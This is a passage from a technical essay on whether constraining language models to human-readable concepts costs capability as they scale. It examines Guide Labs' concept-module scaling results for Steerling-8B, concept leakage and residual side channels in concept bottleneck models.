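Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study how often this kind of choice exists. They define the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. It contains every model in some class whose training loss is close to that of the best one:

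*R*(*θ*) = {*f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + *θ*}.

The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the whole class in this set. A large set is more likely to include a model with some extra property, such as being readable. Semenova and colleagues prove that the set must include a simpler model under certain conditions, chiefly that simpler models can approximate the more complicated ones closely enough.

They then tried decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 public data sets. In all 52, allowing more complicated models reduced the training error at first, then made little further difference. They also found that when the Rashomon set is large, most standard methods perform about equally well. This gives practitioners an easy test. If several very different methods get similar scores on a problem, it is worth looking for a readable model that does too.

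Language modelling does badly on that test, because the large and widening gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and transformers does not suggest a wide choice of equally good models. The 52 data sets were also small tables, and such tables usually have named columns. With photographs or raw text, much of the task is working out what the columns should be.

Even when a readable model exists, it may be hard to find. Finding the best small decision tree or list of rules can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem.

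The argument also depends on what counts as "almost as accurate". In the worked example above, the network with 10,000 nameable skills is always within 0.01*c* of the baseline. If *θ* is 0.01*c*, this network counts as almost as accurate at every scale, even when an unconstrained network 10,000 times smaller than the baseline would do just as well. The compute-equivalent cost of a readable model can therefore still grow when its loss is nearly the same as the baseline's.

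### Natural abstractions

A more optimistic argument is that capable systems will arrive at human concepts without anyone forcing them to. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides this idea into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system; these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought; and many different kinds of learner will discover roughly the same ones. In one of Wentworth's examples, a box of bouncing balls, tiny uncertainties about the balls' starting positions grow until nobody can tell where any ball is, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. To predict the box's effect on its surroundings, any learner needs only those three numbers.

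If the hypothesis is true, holding a network to human concepts mostly means requiring it to use concepts it would have formed anyway. The cost should then shrink as networks get better at finding those concepts, as in the rising part of Olah's curve.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that some concepts must carry over from one learner to another. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each learner's variable must satisfy mediation, which means that it accounts for everything the observations have in common, so once you know the variable, seeing *X*₁ doesn't help you predict *X*₂. Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy if she could work it out from either observation alone. If it has both properties, it is a natural latent and must be a function of Bob's variable,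 whichever one he uses.

The reason is that Bob's variable has to account for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. Alice's variable can be worked out from either observation alone, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's variable must contain it. This redundancy is necessary as well as sufficient for the guarantee, because Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his variable, so each must determine Alice's. Temperature is an example. Two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be worked out from either chunk, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk are unrelated to those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the guarantee holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

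Holding an AI system to human concepts loses little capability only if the distinctions the system uses are functions of concepts people have. That puts the system in Alice's place and people in Bob's, and the theorem then applies only where the two make the same predictions. A system that is better than people at predicting something does not meet that condition, and this is where Olah expected alien concepts. With the roles reversed, the theorem shows that people's natural concepts can be recovered from the system wherever the two make the same predictions, but the system may also have many other concepts.

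A concept can also be a function of human concepts without being readable. The positions and velocities of all the molecules in a gas determine its temperature, but someone with a list of them might have no idea what temperature is. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if each observation fully determines some shared quantity and the observations are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate.

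One piece of evidence that different learners converge on the same concepts is how babies learn words. A baby needs only a handful of examples, which would be impossible if it had not already narrowed down what a word might mean. But babies and their parents have very similar brains, so this is only weak evidence about what a different kind of learner would do. There may also be natural concepts that people have yet to discover. Some civilisations did arithmetic without the number zero, which now seems obvious to anyone who has learned it. An AI system could similarly discover a natural concept before we do, and a vocabulary fixed today would exclude it.

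Whether the cost grows may depend on the kind of concept. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced systems will keep roughly human concepts for everyday things, because the features people use to recognize dogs may be the best guide to which animals people call dogs. It expects alien concepts in physics and mathematics, where people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts with more useful ones. Fundamental physics has gained new concepts since the ancient Greeks, while our concept of a dog has changed little. The need to save computation may limit the shift to alien concepts, since classical mechanics predicts a cannonball's path well enough without quantum mechanics. If the essay is right, the cost would stay low on tasks where human categories define the correct answer, such as grading arthritis on a knee x-ray, and grow mainly on tasks where they don't, such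 as scientific prediction.

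## Models trained through named concepts at increasing sizes

The most direct way to test these arguments is to train the same network with and without a human-concept constraint, at several sizes, and compare the losses. Guide Labs did this with language models for its June 2026 report. The company has a commercial stake in the answer. Its invitation-only chat platform, Clarity, runs on Steerling-8B, the largest model in the report, and it is looking for partner companies.

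### How the concept module works

An ordinary language model turns the text at each position into a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. A final layer, the read-out, turns *h* into a score for every possible token. Guide Labs inserts a concept module between the two, which rewrites *h* as a sum of three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

*k̂* comes from 33,732 labelled concepts, such as legal topics, medical topics and apologies. A small network gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, and the module sums the concepts' learned vectors, weighted by their activations. *û* is computed the same way from 101,196 discovered concepts. Nobody labels these in advance, so the model can use them for whatever helps its predictions. The residual, *ε*, is what remains of *h* after the module subtracts *k̂* and *û*. Because the read-out is linear, each concept and the residual add separate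 amounts to every token's score.

The residual makes up any difference, so the three parts always add up to the original *h*. The constraint therefore has to come from the way the model learns. During training, a concept loss penalises the model for misjudging which labelled concepts are present. The labels apply to whole passages and don't show which tokens express a concept, so the module computes the probability that the concept appears at least once:

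*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…(1 − *kₙ*)

Here *k*₁ to *kₙ* are the concept's activations at each token. One high activation is enough to make *P* high. For example, in a passage of three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, *P* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.84.

Two more penalties push the discovered concepts to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out, and to avoid duplicating them. The company also sets some of the residual to zero at random, so that the model can't depend on it. For much of training, the company often replaces the model's guesses about the labelled concepts with the correct labels, which discourages leakage.

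This constraint is looser than the one on Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, which could base its predictions only on 112 attributes. Three-quarters of the module's concepts are not labeled in advance, and the residual has no human meaning. A test model without the residual predicted text much worse.

No list of concepts existed for text on this scale, so Guide Labs built one with other AI models. A language model tagged passages from millions of documents, a clustering step merged the tags into concepts, and a smaller network then labelled about 11 billion passages. People checked only a sample. For 100 concepts, nine annotators looked at the words that were unusually common in passages with that label and tried to say what the concept was. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%, though the test was hard because they didn't see the passages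 themselves. Annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. Some of the 33,732 labelled concepts may still not be ones that people would recognise.

The comparison with the baselines is also less fair because the labels came from models trained on other text, which gave the concept models information that the baselines never had. If this information helped them predict text, the comparison would understate how much training through named concepts worsens prediction.

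### The scaling experiment

Guide Labs trained two families of next-token predictors and two of diffusion models, with one family of each type including the concept module and the other omitting it. For each family, the company set four compute budgets and trained four to six models of different sizes at each budget, giving smaller models more text so that all of them used about the same compute. A model that is too small can't learn enough, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough text. The lowest loss, at a size in between, is the best achievable with that budget. A straight line through a family's four lowest losses, on logarithmic axes, gives its scaling exponent.

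The company describes this as a comparison across three orders of magnitude of compute, but the compute budgets for models with and without the module overlap only from 10¹⁹ to about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a tenfold range. The company gets the wider range by including Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no matching model without the module.

The table gives the fitted exponents and the fitted irreducible losses, with 90% intervals in brackets.

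| Family | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no module | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token, with module | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion, no module | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with module | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 1.942 (1.00 to 2.10) |

### A fixed offset or a narrowing gap

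In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues had already called the increase in loss a "fixed tax". They compared three model sizes in each family and found that the loss lines with and without the module were essentially parallel on logarithmic axes, which means that the constraint raises the loss by the same percentage at every scale. If the lines are also straight, a model with the module needs a constant multiple of the compute to reach the same loss as one without it. With an exponent of −0.060, for example, a 1% higher loss corresponds to needing about 1.2 times the compute.

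The lines in the June 2026 report have different slopes, because the fixed offset that Guide Labs describes there is a difference in exponents. With each tenfold increase in compute, the constrained model's loss relative to the baseline's falls by 2.3% in the next-token pair and by 4.3% in the diffusion pair, so on these fits the constrained model's disadvantage shrinks as compute grows.

The company's table lists the slopes of the lines but not their heights, so it doesn't show how much compute the constrained models would need to overtake the baselines if the trends continued. If the constrained loss were 10% higher than the baseline loss at 10¹⁹ operations, the lines would cross at about 1.4 × 10²³ operations for next-token models and 1.5 × 10²¹ for diffusion models. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, was trained with 50 times more compute than the diffusion crossing point.

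But the straight line for the concept diffusion models had already failed by then. It predicted a loss of about 2.25 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. Working backwards from that prediction puts the line at about 3.3 at the largest budget in the experiment. Between that point and Steerling-8B, the loss fell with an effective exponent of only about −0.04, roughly half the fitted value and less steep than the −0.053 of the small baselines. The steeper fitted exponent therefore can't reliably predict loss at larger sizes. The gap may not have widened, though, because the baselines would probably have levelled off too, and Steerling-8B trained on a different mixture of text.

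The exponents are also uncertain because each line is fitted to only four points, although the intervals for the two members of each pair don't overlap. For the diffusion models, the same baseline models gave exponents from −0.039 to −0.071 depending on which of four loss estimators was used, a wider spread than the difference between the models with and without concepts. The company used one estimator for both, which makes the comparison fairer, but another estimator might give a different rate of narrowing.

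The fits for the best model size are even less consistent. When compute rises tenfold, the best size for a next-token model grows 3.4-fold without the module and 4.2-fold with it. For diffusion models, the change is in the opposite direction, from 4.3-fold without the module to 3.2-fold with it. The 3.2-fold figure comes from an exponent of 0.503 in the report's tables, but one passage gives that exponent as 0.686, which would make the growth 4.9-fold.

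### Why the gap might narrow in small models

Guide Labs attributes the steeper slope to the module being a heavier burden for small networks. This explanation can be checked against the module's share of training compute, which the table lists next to its share of parameters. The compute shares come from the company's own formula.

| Parameters without the module | Module's share of parameters | Module's share of training compute |
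|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 66% |
| 198 million | 38% | 24% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% | 4% |

By a rough calculation, the module's shrinking share of compute could account for about a third of the narrowing. Suppose the best next-token model grows from 198 million to 1.5 billion parameters over the four concept budgets, which is close to what the fitted exponent implies. The module then uses 24% of the compute at the smallest budget and 9% at the largest. With an exponent of −0.060, losing that much compute raises the loss by about 1.6% and 0.5% respectively, so the shrinking share would narrow the gap by about 1.1%. The fitted exponents imply a narrowing of about 3.4% over the same range.

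The rest could have several causes. A tiny network may be unable to make good use of 33,732 concepts, as the company suggests, or larger networks may lose less by representing text through concepts. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but they have different implications because the overhead can't fall below zero. Once it is negligible, any further change in the gap would have to come from the constraint itself.

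The overhead also stays small only if the list of concepts is short. Each labelled concept needs two parameters for every number in the hidden state, one to detect the concept and one to represent it. In Steerling-8B, that is 8,192 parameters per concept. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. With this design, a million labelled concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the entire current model has.

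The fitted irreducible losses don't show whether the module permanently raises loss either. In both pairs, the fitted value is about 0.7 nats lower with the module, which is implausible. The intervals around these values are between 0.4 and 1.1 nats wide, so a permanent increase of 0.05 or 0.1 nats could easily go undetected.

The theory of skills in the previous section predicts that the loss gap will grow visibly for language models with a fixed vocabulary. Guide Labs' vocabulary was fixed and its gap seems to have narrowed, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because the model's discovered concepts or its residual can still represent skills that nobody has named. At 1.5 billion parameters, increasing the number of discovered concepts from three to five times the number of labelled ones brought no measurable improvement, so the model already seemed to have enough room for unnamed skills.

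### The 8-billion-parameter model

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with the concept module, on 1.35 trillion tokens. The formula with an irreducible loss had predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, 0.11 below the actual loss. That is a fairly good forecast for a model that used about 250 times more compute than the largest models in the experiment. But it doesn't show how the module affected capability, because Guide Labs didn't train an 8-billion-parameter baseline without the module.

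It compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size from other developers. It says these models used 2 to 16 times more compute, and that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of their average score on seven benchmarks (51.6% against 57.8%). Steerling-8B beat two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

Those two wins depend on one benchmark, GSM8K, which consists of school-level mathematics word problems. Steerling-8B scored 44.4% on it, against 13.1% for LLaMA2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. The table shows the averages with and without GSM8K.

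| Model | Average of all seven benchmarks (%) | Average without GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B comes last if GSM8K is excluded. Its high score on that mathematics test probably has little to do with concepts. At the end of its main training run, it solved only 14.0% of the problems. The company then trained it on another 150 billion tokens with much more mathematics and code, and the score rose to 44.4%.

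Other decisions lowered Steerling-8B's scores. The company masked more of the text as training went on, reaching about 80%. Around the midpoint, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall, and it eventually dropped about a quarter below its peak. The company blames the heavy masking. After the extra training, which masked about half of the text on average, the score rose from 29.8% to 46.4%. A better masking schedule from the start might have given a stronger model with the same concept module.

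The comparison with other developers' models therefore mixes the effect of the constraint with differences in data, compute and training method. It shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not how much better Steerling-8B would be without one. All seven models are also small and weak by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the most capable systems.

### Whether larger models use the concepts better

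Even if the loss has no clear trend, we can check whether larger models recognise the named concepts more reliably, which would be one reason to expect the penalty for using those concepts to shrink.

Guide Labs found that the concept loss fell as compute increased, in both next-token and diffusion models. Steerling-8B's final concept loss was about 0.002. If this figure is an average over all concepts, as its size suggests, even a crude guess would have a low loss, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. For example, if 15 of the 33,732 labels applied to a typical passage, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.004.

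Ismail and colleagues had measured detection differently, using the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random passage that contains a concept than to one that doesn't. The AUC stayed flat across their three model sizes. The two results are compatible, since a model can become better at estimating probabilities without becoming better at ranking passages. But they make it less certain that larger models recognise concepts better in a way that matters.

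A second measure, called alignment, tests whether each concept's vector has the meaning its label suggests. Guide Labs found the tokens that each vector promoted most strongly, and had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well they matched the concept's name and description. A vector labelled "apology", for instance, should promote words like "sorry". The main training objective does not directly reward such a match, but the ratings still rose with compute. Steerling-8B reached 3.77, slightly below the 3.87 predicted from the smaller models.

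The labelled and discovered concepts also overlapped less in models with more compute. Steerling-8B scored 1.55 on the company's measure of this overlap, where lower is better, compared with a predicted 2.19. But the trends were noisy, with compute explaining between half and three-quarters of the variation between models.

Part of this noise came from treating all compute as equivalent. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post from August, separates the number of parameters, *P*, from the number of training tokens, *D*. It fits each measure *m* with the formula

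*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A*·*P*^(−*α*) + *B*·*D*^(−*β*)),

where *e* is the value that the measure approaches as models grow and see more text. The sign depends on whether a lower or higher value is better. This explained between 62% and 94% of the variation, compared with 49% to 75% for compute alone. A formula with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better, but the separate exponents also reveal a difference between the measures. Detecting concepts and keeping the labelled ones separate from the discovered ones depended mostly on the number of parameters. Alignment depended mostly on the amount of text.

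A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model trained on less text, which would recognise the concepts more reliably, and a smaller model trained on more text, which would use them in a way closer to their human meaning. Guide Labs suggests that a larger hidden state has more room for a large set of concepts, and that more examples clarify what each concept means.

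Steerling-8B's training run, the only one that went far beyond the small models, doesn't fit this pattern very well. Its alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third of the run and then fell back despite more training text, ending at 3.73 after 1.2 trillion tokens. Its concept loss fell early and then rose slightly. Guide Labs attributes a late increase in the overlap between labelled and discovered concepts to its training schedule, and the schedule may have affected the other measures too.

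One of the company's smaller experiments tests more directly whether holding a model to human meanings makes it perform worse. The company trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It kept replacing half of one version's guesses about the labelled concepts with the correct labels, and gradually stopped doing so for the other. Alignment climbed to about 3.7 with the continued corrections and stalled near 2.6 without them, but the two versions did about equally well on validation loss and on two benchmarks. At this size, making the vectors mean what their labels say did not measurably hurt performance. The company didn't repeat the comparison at other sizes, so it can't show whether the effect changes as models grow.

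### Prototypes and proteins

In December 2025, Guide Labs also released results for PRISM, a family of language models with a different kind of readable layer. PRISM expresses each hidden state as a mixture of a few prototypes, plus a residual. A prototype is a pattern the model learns from a cluster of similar training examples, such as the standard phrases in reports of clinical trials. The largest version has 16,384 prototypes. At sizes from about 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM's loss and benchmark scores stayed within 5% of those of unconstrained models.

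This 5% upper limit is loose. At a loss of 3 nats, it allows 0.15 nats of added loss, and it would hold whether the added loss grew from 1% to 5% as the models got larger or shrank from 5% to 1%. PRISM also doesn't have to use human concepts. Another model names the prototypes after training, and more than half of them deal with word forms and grammar. PRISM is therefore better evidence about how much building a prediction from a few separate parts raises loss than about how much choosing those parts from a human vocabulary does.

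Protein models also provide evidence. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so a language model can treat it as text with an alphabet of about 20 letters. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Frey, 2024) describes models that learn to fill in hidden amino acids through a layer in which each neuron stands for one concept. A linear read-out turns the concept values into predictions, much as in the language models above. The models range from 24 million to 3 billion parameters, a 125-fold increase.

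Frey's motivation was partly practical. Someone designing a drug who wants a protein with a particular property can change the value of the corresponding concept before the model fills in the sequence. Intervening this way changed the desired properties three times as much as Frey's comparison methods did.

The models' perplexity and performance on other protein tasks were "comparable" to those of ordinary protein language models. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so a model that guessed evenly among 20 amino acids would have a perplexity of 20. If the constraint raised perplexity by 5%, it would raise the loss by about 0.05 nats, whatever the starting point. Two models with similar perplexities can therefore differ in loss by enough to matter for the compute-equivalent cost, particularly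 when the baseline is close to its irreducible loss.

The protein result makes it less likely that a concept layer causes a sudden loss of performance somewhere below 3 billion parameters. But it isn't independent support for Guide Labs' findings, because Guide Labs lists the study among its team's earlier work.

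## Information that bypasses the named concepts

A model with a concept layer can match its unconstrained baseline while using information that its human concepts don't express. That information can reach the output through the concepts' numerical values (leakage) or through unnamed parts of the network, such as the residual in Guide Labs' models. Both routes reduce the measured loss of capability without making human concepts better suited to the task.

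### What a score of 0.73 can carry

The bird program's extractor outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the yes-or-no concept "red wing". Suppose any value above 0.5 counts as yes. If both parts of the network train together, the extractor could learn to output 0.73 for red-winged blackbirds and 0.91 for cardinals. A check of the concept would find no mistakes, because both birds have red wings, but the exact number also encodes the species.

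An inference layer that only computes weighted sums can still read this code. If *v* is the concept's value and *vₖ* is the value the extractor uses for species *k*, the layer can give that species the score

2*vₖv* − *vₖ*² = *v*² − (*v* − *vₖ*)².

The species whose value is closest to *v* then gets the highest score. When *v* is 0.73, the blackbird scores 0.53 and the cardinal 0.50. When *v* is 0.91, the cardinal scores 0.83 and the blackbird 0.80. One concept could separate many species this way, as long as the extractor sets its value precisely enough.

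Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, produced this kind of leakage in a synthetic task with two concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least one concept was present. They trained the two parts of a "hard" bottleneck separately and rounded each concept to 0 or 1, which rules out leakage by design. Before rounding, the values for the first concept were close to 0 or 1, except for a group of uncertain cases near 0.5. In a bottleneck whose parts were trained together, without rounding, the first concept's values also varied with the second concept and with the answer. When the researchers cut the weight on concept errors from 1 to 0.01, those values followed the answer more closely than they followed the concept.

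Koh and colleagues used the same weight of 0.01 per concept in their joint bird model, the one that lost only 2.4 points of accuracy. With 112 concepts, the total weight on matching the concept labels was greater than in the two-concept task, but the 2.4-point loss still comes from the setting that allows the most leakage.

### Measuring leakage

The usual definition relies on mutual information. *I*(*A*;*B*) is the average amount by which learning *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*, measured in bits. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, says that a concept leaks information about the task when

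*I*(*Ĉ*;*Y*) > *I*(*C*;*Y*),

where *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* is the model's representation of it and *Y* is the right answer.

The two-concept task shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The answer is then "yes" three-quarters of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. If the first concept is present, the answer must be "yes", and if it is absent, the answer depends on the second concept and is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Knowing the first concept therefore reduces the uncertainty to 0.5 bits on average, so *I*(*C*;*Y*) is about 0.31 bits. A concept value that fully revealed the answer would carry all 0.81 bits.

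Parisini and colleagues built two scores on this idea. The concepts-task leakage score measures extra information about the answer, and the interconcept leakage score measures extra information about the other concepts. They found that the scores were good predictors of how a model's accuracy changes when people correct its concepts, and better than earlier measures.

Leakage can make corrections harmful. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describes. If the value for tumour grade also contains clues about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will overwrite those clues, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

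A stricter measure ignores the answer and asks whether the value contains anything besides its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the standard training penalty makes each component predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other things. In the worst case, a single component could encode the entire photograph. They therefore train their models to minimise

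*I*(*Z*;*X*|*C*),

the information that a component *Z* carries about the input *X* once the concept *C* is known. Under their assumptions, this amounts to pulling the component toward 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent. The average squared distance from those targets then indicates how much else the component is carrying.

These two measures can give different results. If the "red wing" value also varied with the brightness of the background, *I*(*Z*;*X*|*C*) would go up, but *I*(*Ĉ*;*Y*) would go up only if brightness helped to identify the species. *I*(*Z*;*X*|*C*), the stricter measure, also counts information about the extractor's uncertainty. An extractor that outputs 0.6 for a blurred red wing and 0.95 for a sharp one is passing on information about the photograph, and many users would want that information.

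Both quantities are hard to estimate on real data, where labels are often wrong or missing. Researchers have also relied heavily on CUB, the collection of bird photographs in Koh and colleagues' experiment. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used it. As an alternative, they made a set of 7,680 cartoon robots with nine body parts. Researchers using the set write the rule that decides each robot's type, so they can work out exactly how much the true concepts reveal about the answer. They can also create a gap on purpose, for example by labelling feet only as pointed or flat when the rule depends on one of ten finer shapes, and then check whether the model fills the gap through leakage.

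### Missing concepts and detection errors

A bottleneck can lose accuracy because its vocabulary lacks a concept the task needs or because the extractor makes mistakes on the concepts the vocabulary includes. Leakage can recover accuracy lost for either reason, but the two kinds of loss should change differently as models become more capable.

Skirzyński and colleagues' second task isolates the effect of mistakes. A model checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain every digit exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true, so no concept is missing. But if each is wrong independently with probability *ε* and the model rounds them to yes or no, it rejects a valid board with probability

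1 − (1 − *ε*)²⁷.

The model rejects 24% of valid boards when its error rate is 1% per concept, and 2.7% when the rate is 0.1%. This part of the capability loss should shrink as models get better at recognising concepts. Better recognition doesn't help with a concept that isn't on the list, so any growing loss would have to come mainly from missing concepts. A study that reports only the total accuracy gap doesn't separate recognition errors from missing concepts.

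### Designs that leave room for extra information

Some designs deliberately make leakage easy. In a concept embedding model, the network computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". It mixes them according to the concept's estimated probability and passes the mixture to the inference layer. A long vector can carry far more information than a yes or no. If a user corrects the concept, the program swaps one vector for the other, but the replacement is computed from the same image and can carry the same extra information.

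These models are often as accurate as unconstrained ones. Parisini and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra task information in the vectors, and conclude that the design favours accuracy over interpretability. The small accuracy gap is therefore poor evidence that human concepts are enough for the task.

Other designs openly give the inference layer unnamed inputs. A hybrid bottleneck, for example, adds neurons with no assigned concepts alongside the labelled ones. Leakage scores calculated from the labelled values alone can completely miss information that passes through these extra neurons. If a network predicted the species from the image through its unnamed neurons, its "red wing" value would not need to carry any extra information. The labelled concepts could then show no leakage while contributing nothing to the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this problem by counting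 such side channels as a form of leakage.

### How much the residual is worth

In Guide Labs' language models, information can bypass the named concepts by two routes, the discovered concepts and the residual. The residual restores whatever the concepts miss, so the concept module doesn't block any information.

To measure the residual's contribution, Guide Labs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with it and another without it. The model without it had a higher loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage from four options, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with the residual. Random guessing would score 25%, so leaving out the residual cut the model's gain over chance by nearly half.

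The company kept the residual, partly because it didn't know how the penalty would compound at larger scale. A scaling study would need to answer that question, but the company ran this comparison at only one size.

Some of the drop may come from the training method rather than from missing information. With the residual, every prediction error can adjust the network directly through the hidden state. The company's settings block such adjustments through the discovered concepts, so a model without the residual probably learns less from its errors. A better training method might narrow the gap.

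A test on the finished 8-billion-parameter model gave a very different result. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' February release announcement, reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But training had prepared the model for this by removing parts of the residual at random, and after more than a trillion tokens its discovered concepts could probably replace much of the residual. Both experiments left the discovered concepts in place, so neither measures how well the model would do with labelled concepts alone.

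### What counts as a concept's contribution

Guide Labs tracks its side channel with a measure called concept contribution. If the labelled concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual add *s_lab*, *s_disc* and *s_res* to an output token's score, the contribution is

(|*s_lab*| + |*s_disc*|) / (|*s_lab*| + |*s_disc*| + |*s_res*|),

averaged over many predictions. Steerling-8B's figure is 0.876, which the company takes to mean that most of each prediction passes through concepts.

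The formula treats discovered concepts the same as labelled ones. It also uses absolute values, so parts that cancel each other still count in full. The table shows three invented cases.

| Labelled part | Discovered part | Residual part | Total score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 5 | −5 | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |

In the second case, the labelled concepts do nothing, but the contribution is the same as in the first. In the third, the labelled and discovered parts cancel, and the residual supplies the entire score. The measure also counts any amount that a part adds equally to every token's score, even though this doesn't change the probabilities.

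The problem is clearest in the model without a residual. Its concept contribution was exactly 1, which the company acknowledges was true by construction, but its predictions were much worse. In another experiment, the company compressed the vectors of the discovered concepts to save memory. The model then relied more on its residual, and contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, but the loss stayed the same. Discovered concepts and the residual seem to be partly interchangeable, so moving information between them can change the measured contribution without changing how much the model depends on human concepts.

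Guide Labs' published values for the small models and for Steerling-8B combine labelled and discovered concepts. A figure for the labelled concepts alone would be more informative. After its final stage of training, Steerling-8B could use up to 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts at each token, but those limits don't show how much each group adds to the scores. Each group's share should be easy to calculate, because Guide Labs has released a notebook that breaks each token's score into the three parts. Finding a trend would require the same breakdown for smaller models.

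Some discovered concepts may count as human ones. Guide Labs interprets them after training by looking at the words each one promotes, and *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. Discovered concepts that people can recognise could be added to the vocabulary, while the rest act as a side channel. The share of the scores that comes from human concepts is therefore somewhere between the labelled share and the combined 0.876, and could be close to either.

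Even the labelled share could include leakage. The training labels apply to whole passages, so the concept loss is the same whether an activation of 0.9 falls on the first word or the last, with zero elsewhere. The model can therefore vary where it activates the concept, and could use the position to carry information about the next token that is unrelated to the concept.

The company's main protection against leakage was to replace some of the model's guesses with correct labels during training. It stopped doing this in the final stage. The substitution had to end at some point, because users' text doesn't come with labels, but none of the company's four interpretability measures directly checks for extra information in the labelled activations.

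### When a level gap means a level cost

A loss gap that stays level as models grow shows that the cost of human concepts is level only if the side channels don't do more of the work in larger models. Suppose a model restricted to human concepts would have a loss gap of *D*, and side channels win back *S* of it. The gap that researchers measure is

*d* = *D* − *S*.

If *D* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 nats while *S* rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the measured gap stays at 0.05. The penalty for relying on human concepts has tripled, but the loss curves would not show it.

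Guide Labs has some evidence that the residual is not becoming dominant. Concept contribution rose with compute in both the next-token and the diffusion models, and it rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during Steerling-8B's main training run. But the trend was weaker than expected. The forecast for Steerling-8B, based on the small models, was 0.919, which would have left the residual with 8.1% of the scores. Its actual share was 12.4%, about one and a half times the forecast.

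Ismail and colleagues had already raised the concern that larger networks have more capacity to get around a bottleneck. They trained simple classifiers to detect labelled concepts from either the concept pathway or the residual. The classifiers did better with the concept pathway, and this advantage held as the models grew. That suggests, reassuringly, that information on labelled concepts still goes mainly through the concept pathway in larger models. But the result is little evidence about the other information a residual might carry, and that information would hide a growing disadvantage of holding models to human concepts.

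A falling share of the scores doesn't guarantee that *S* is falling either, because concept contribution is averaged over tokens and isn't measured in nats. Suppose the residual did nothing on 99% of tokens and lowered the loss by 10 nats on each of the others. The average loss would fall by 0.1 nats, but the average contribution would hardly change. This could easily happen if, as the theory of skills suggests, the distinctions people haven't named are mostly rarely used. Larger models would learn more of these distinctions, and the residual or the discovered concepts could carry them without adding much to the typical score.

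A direct test would be to train models at several sizes with labelled concepts only and compare each with its unconstrained baseline. A test that needs less compute would be to remove the residual and the discovered concepts from finished models and measure how much the loss rises at each size. This second test would exaggerate the damage, since the models were not trained to work without their discovered concepts, but a clear trend across sizes would still be informative.

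### The case for leakage

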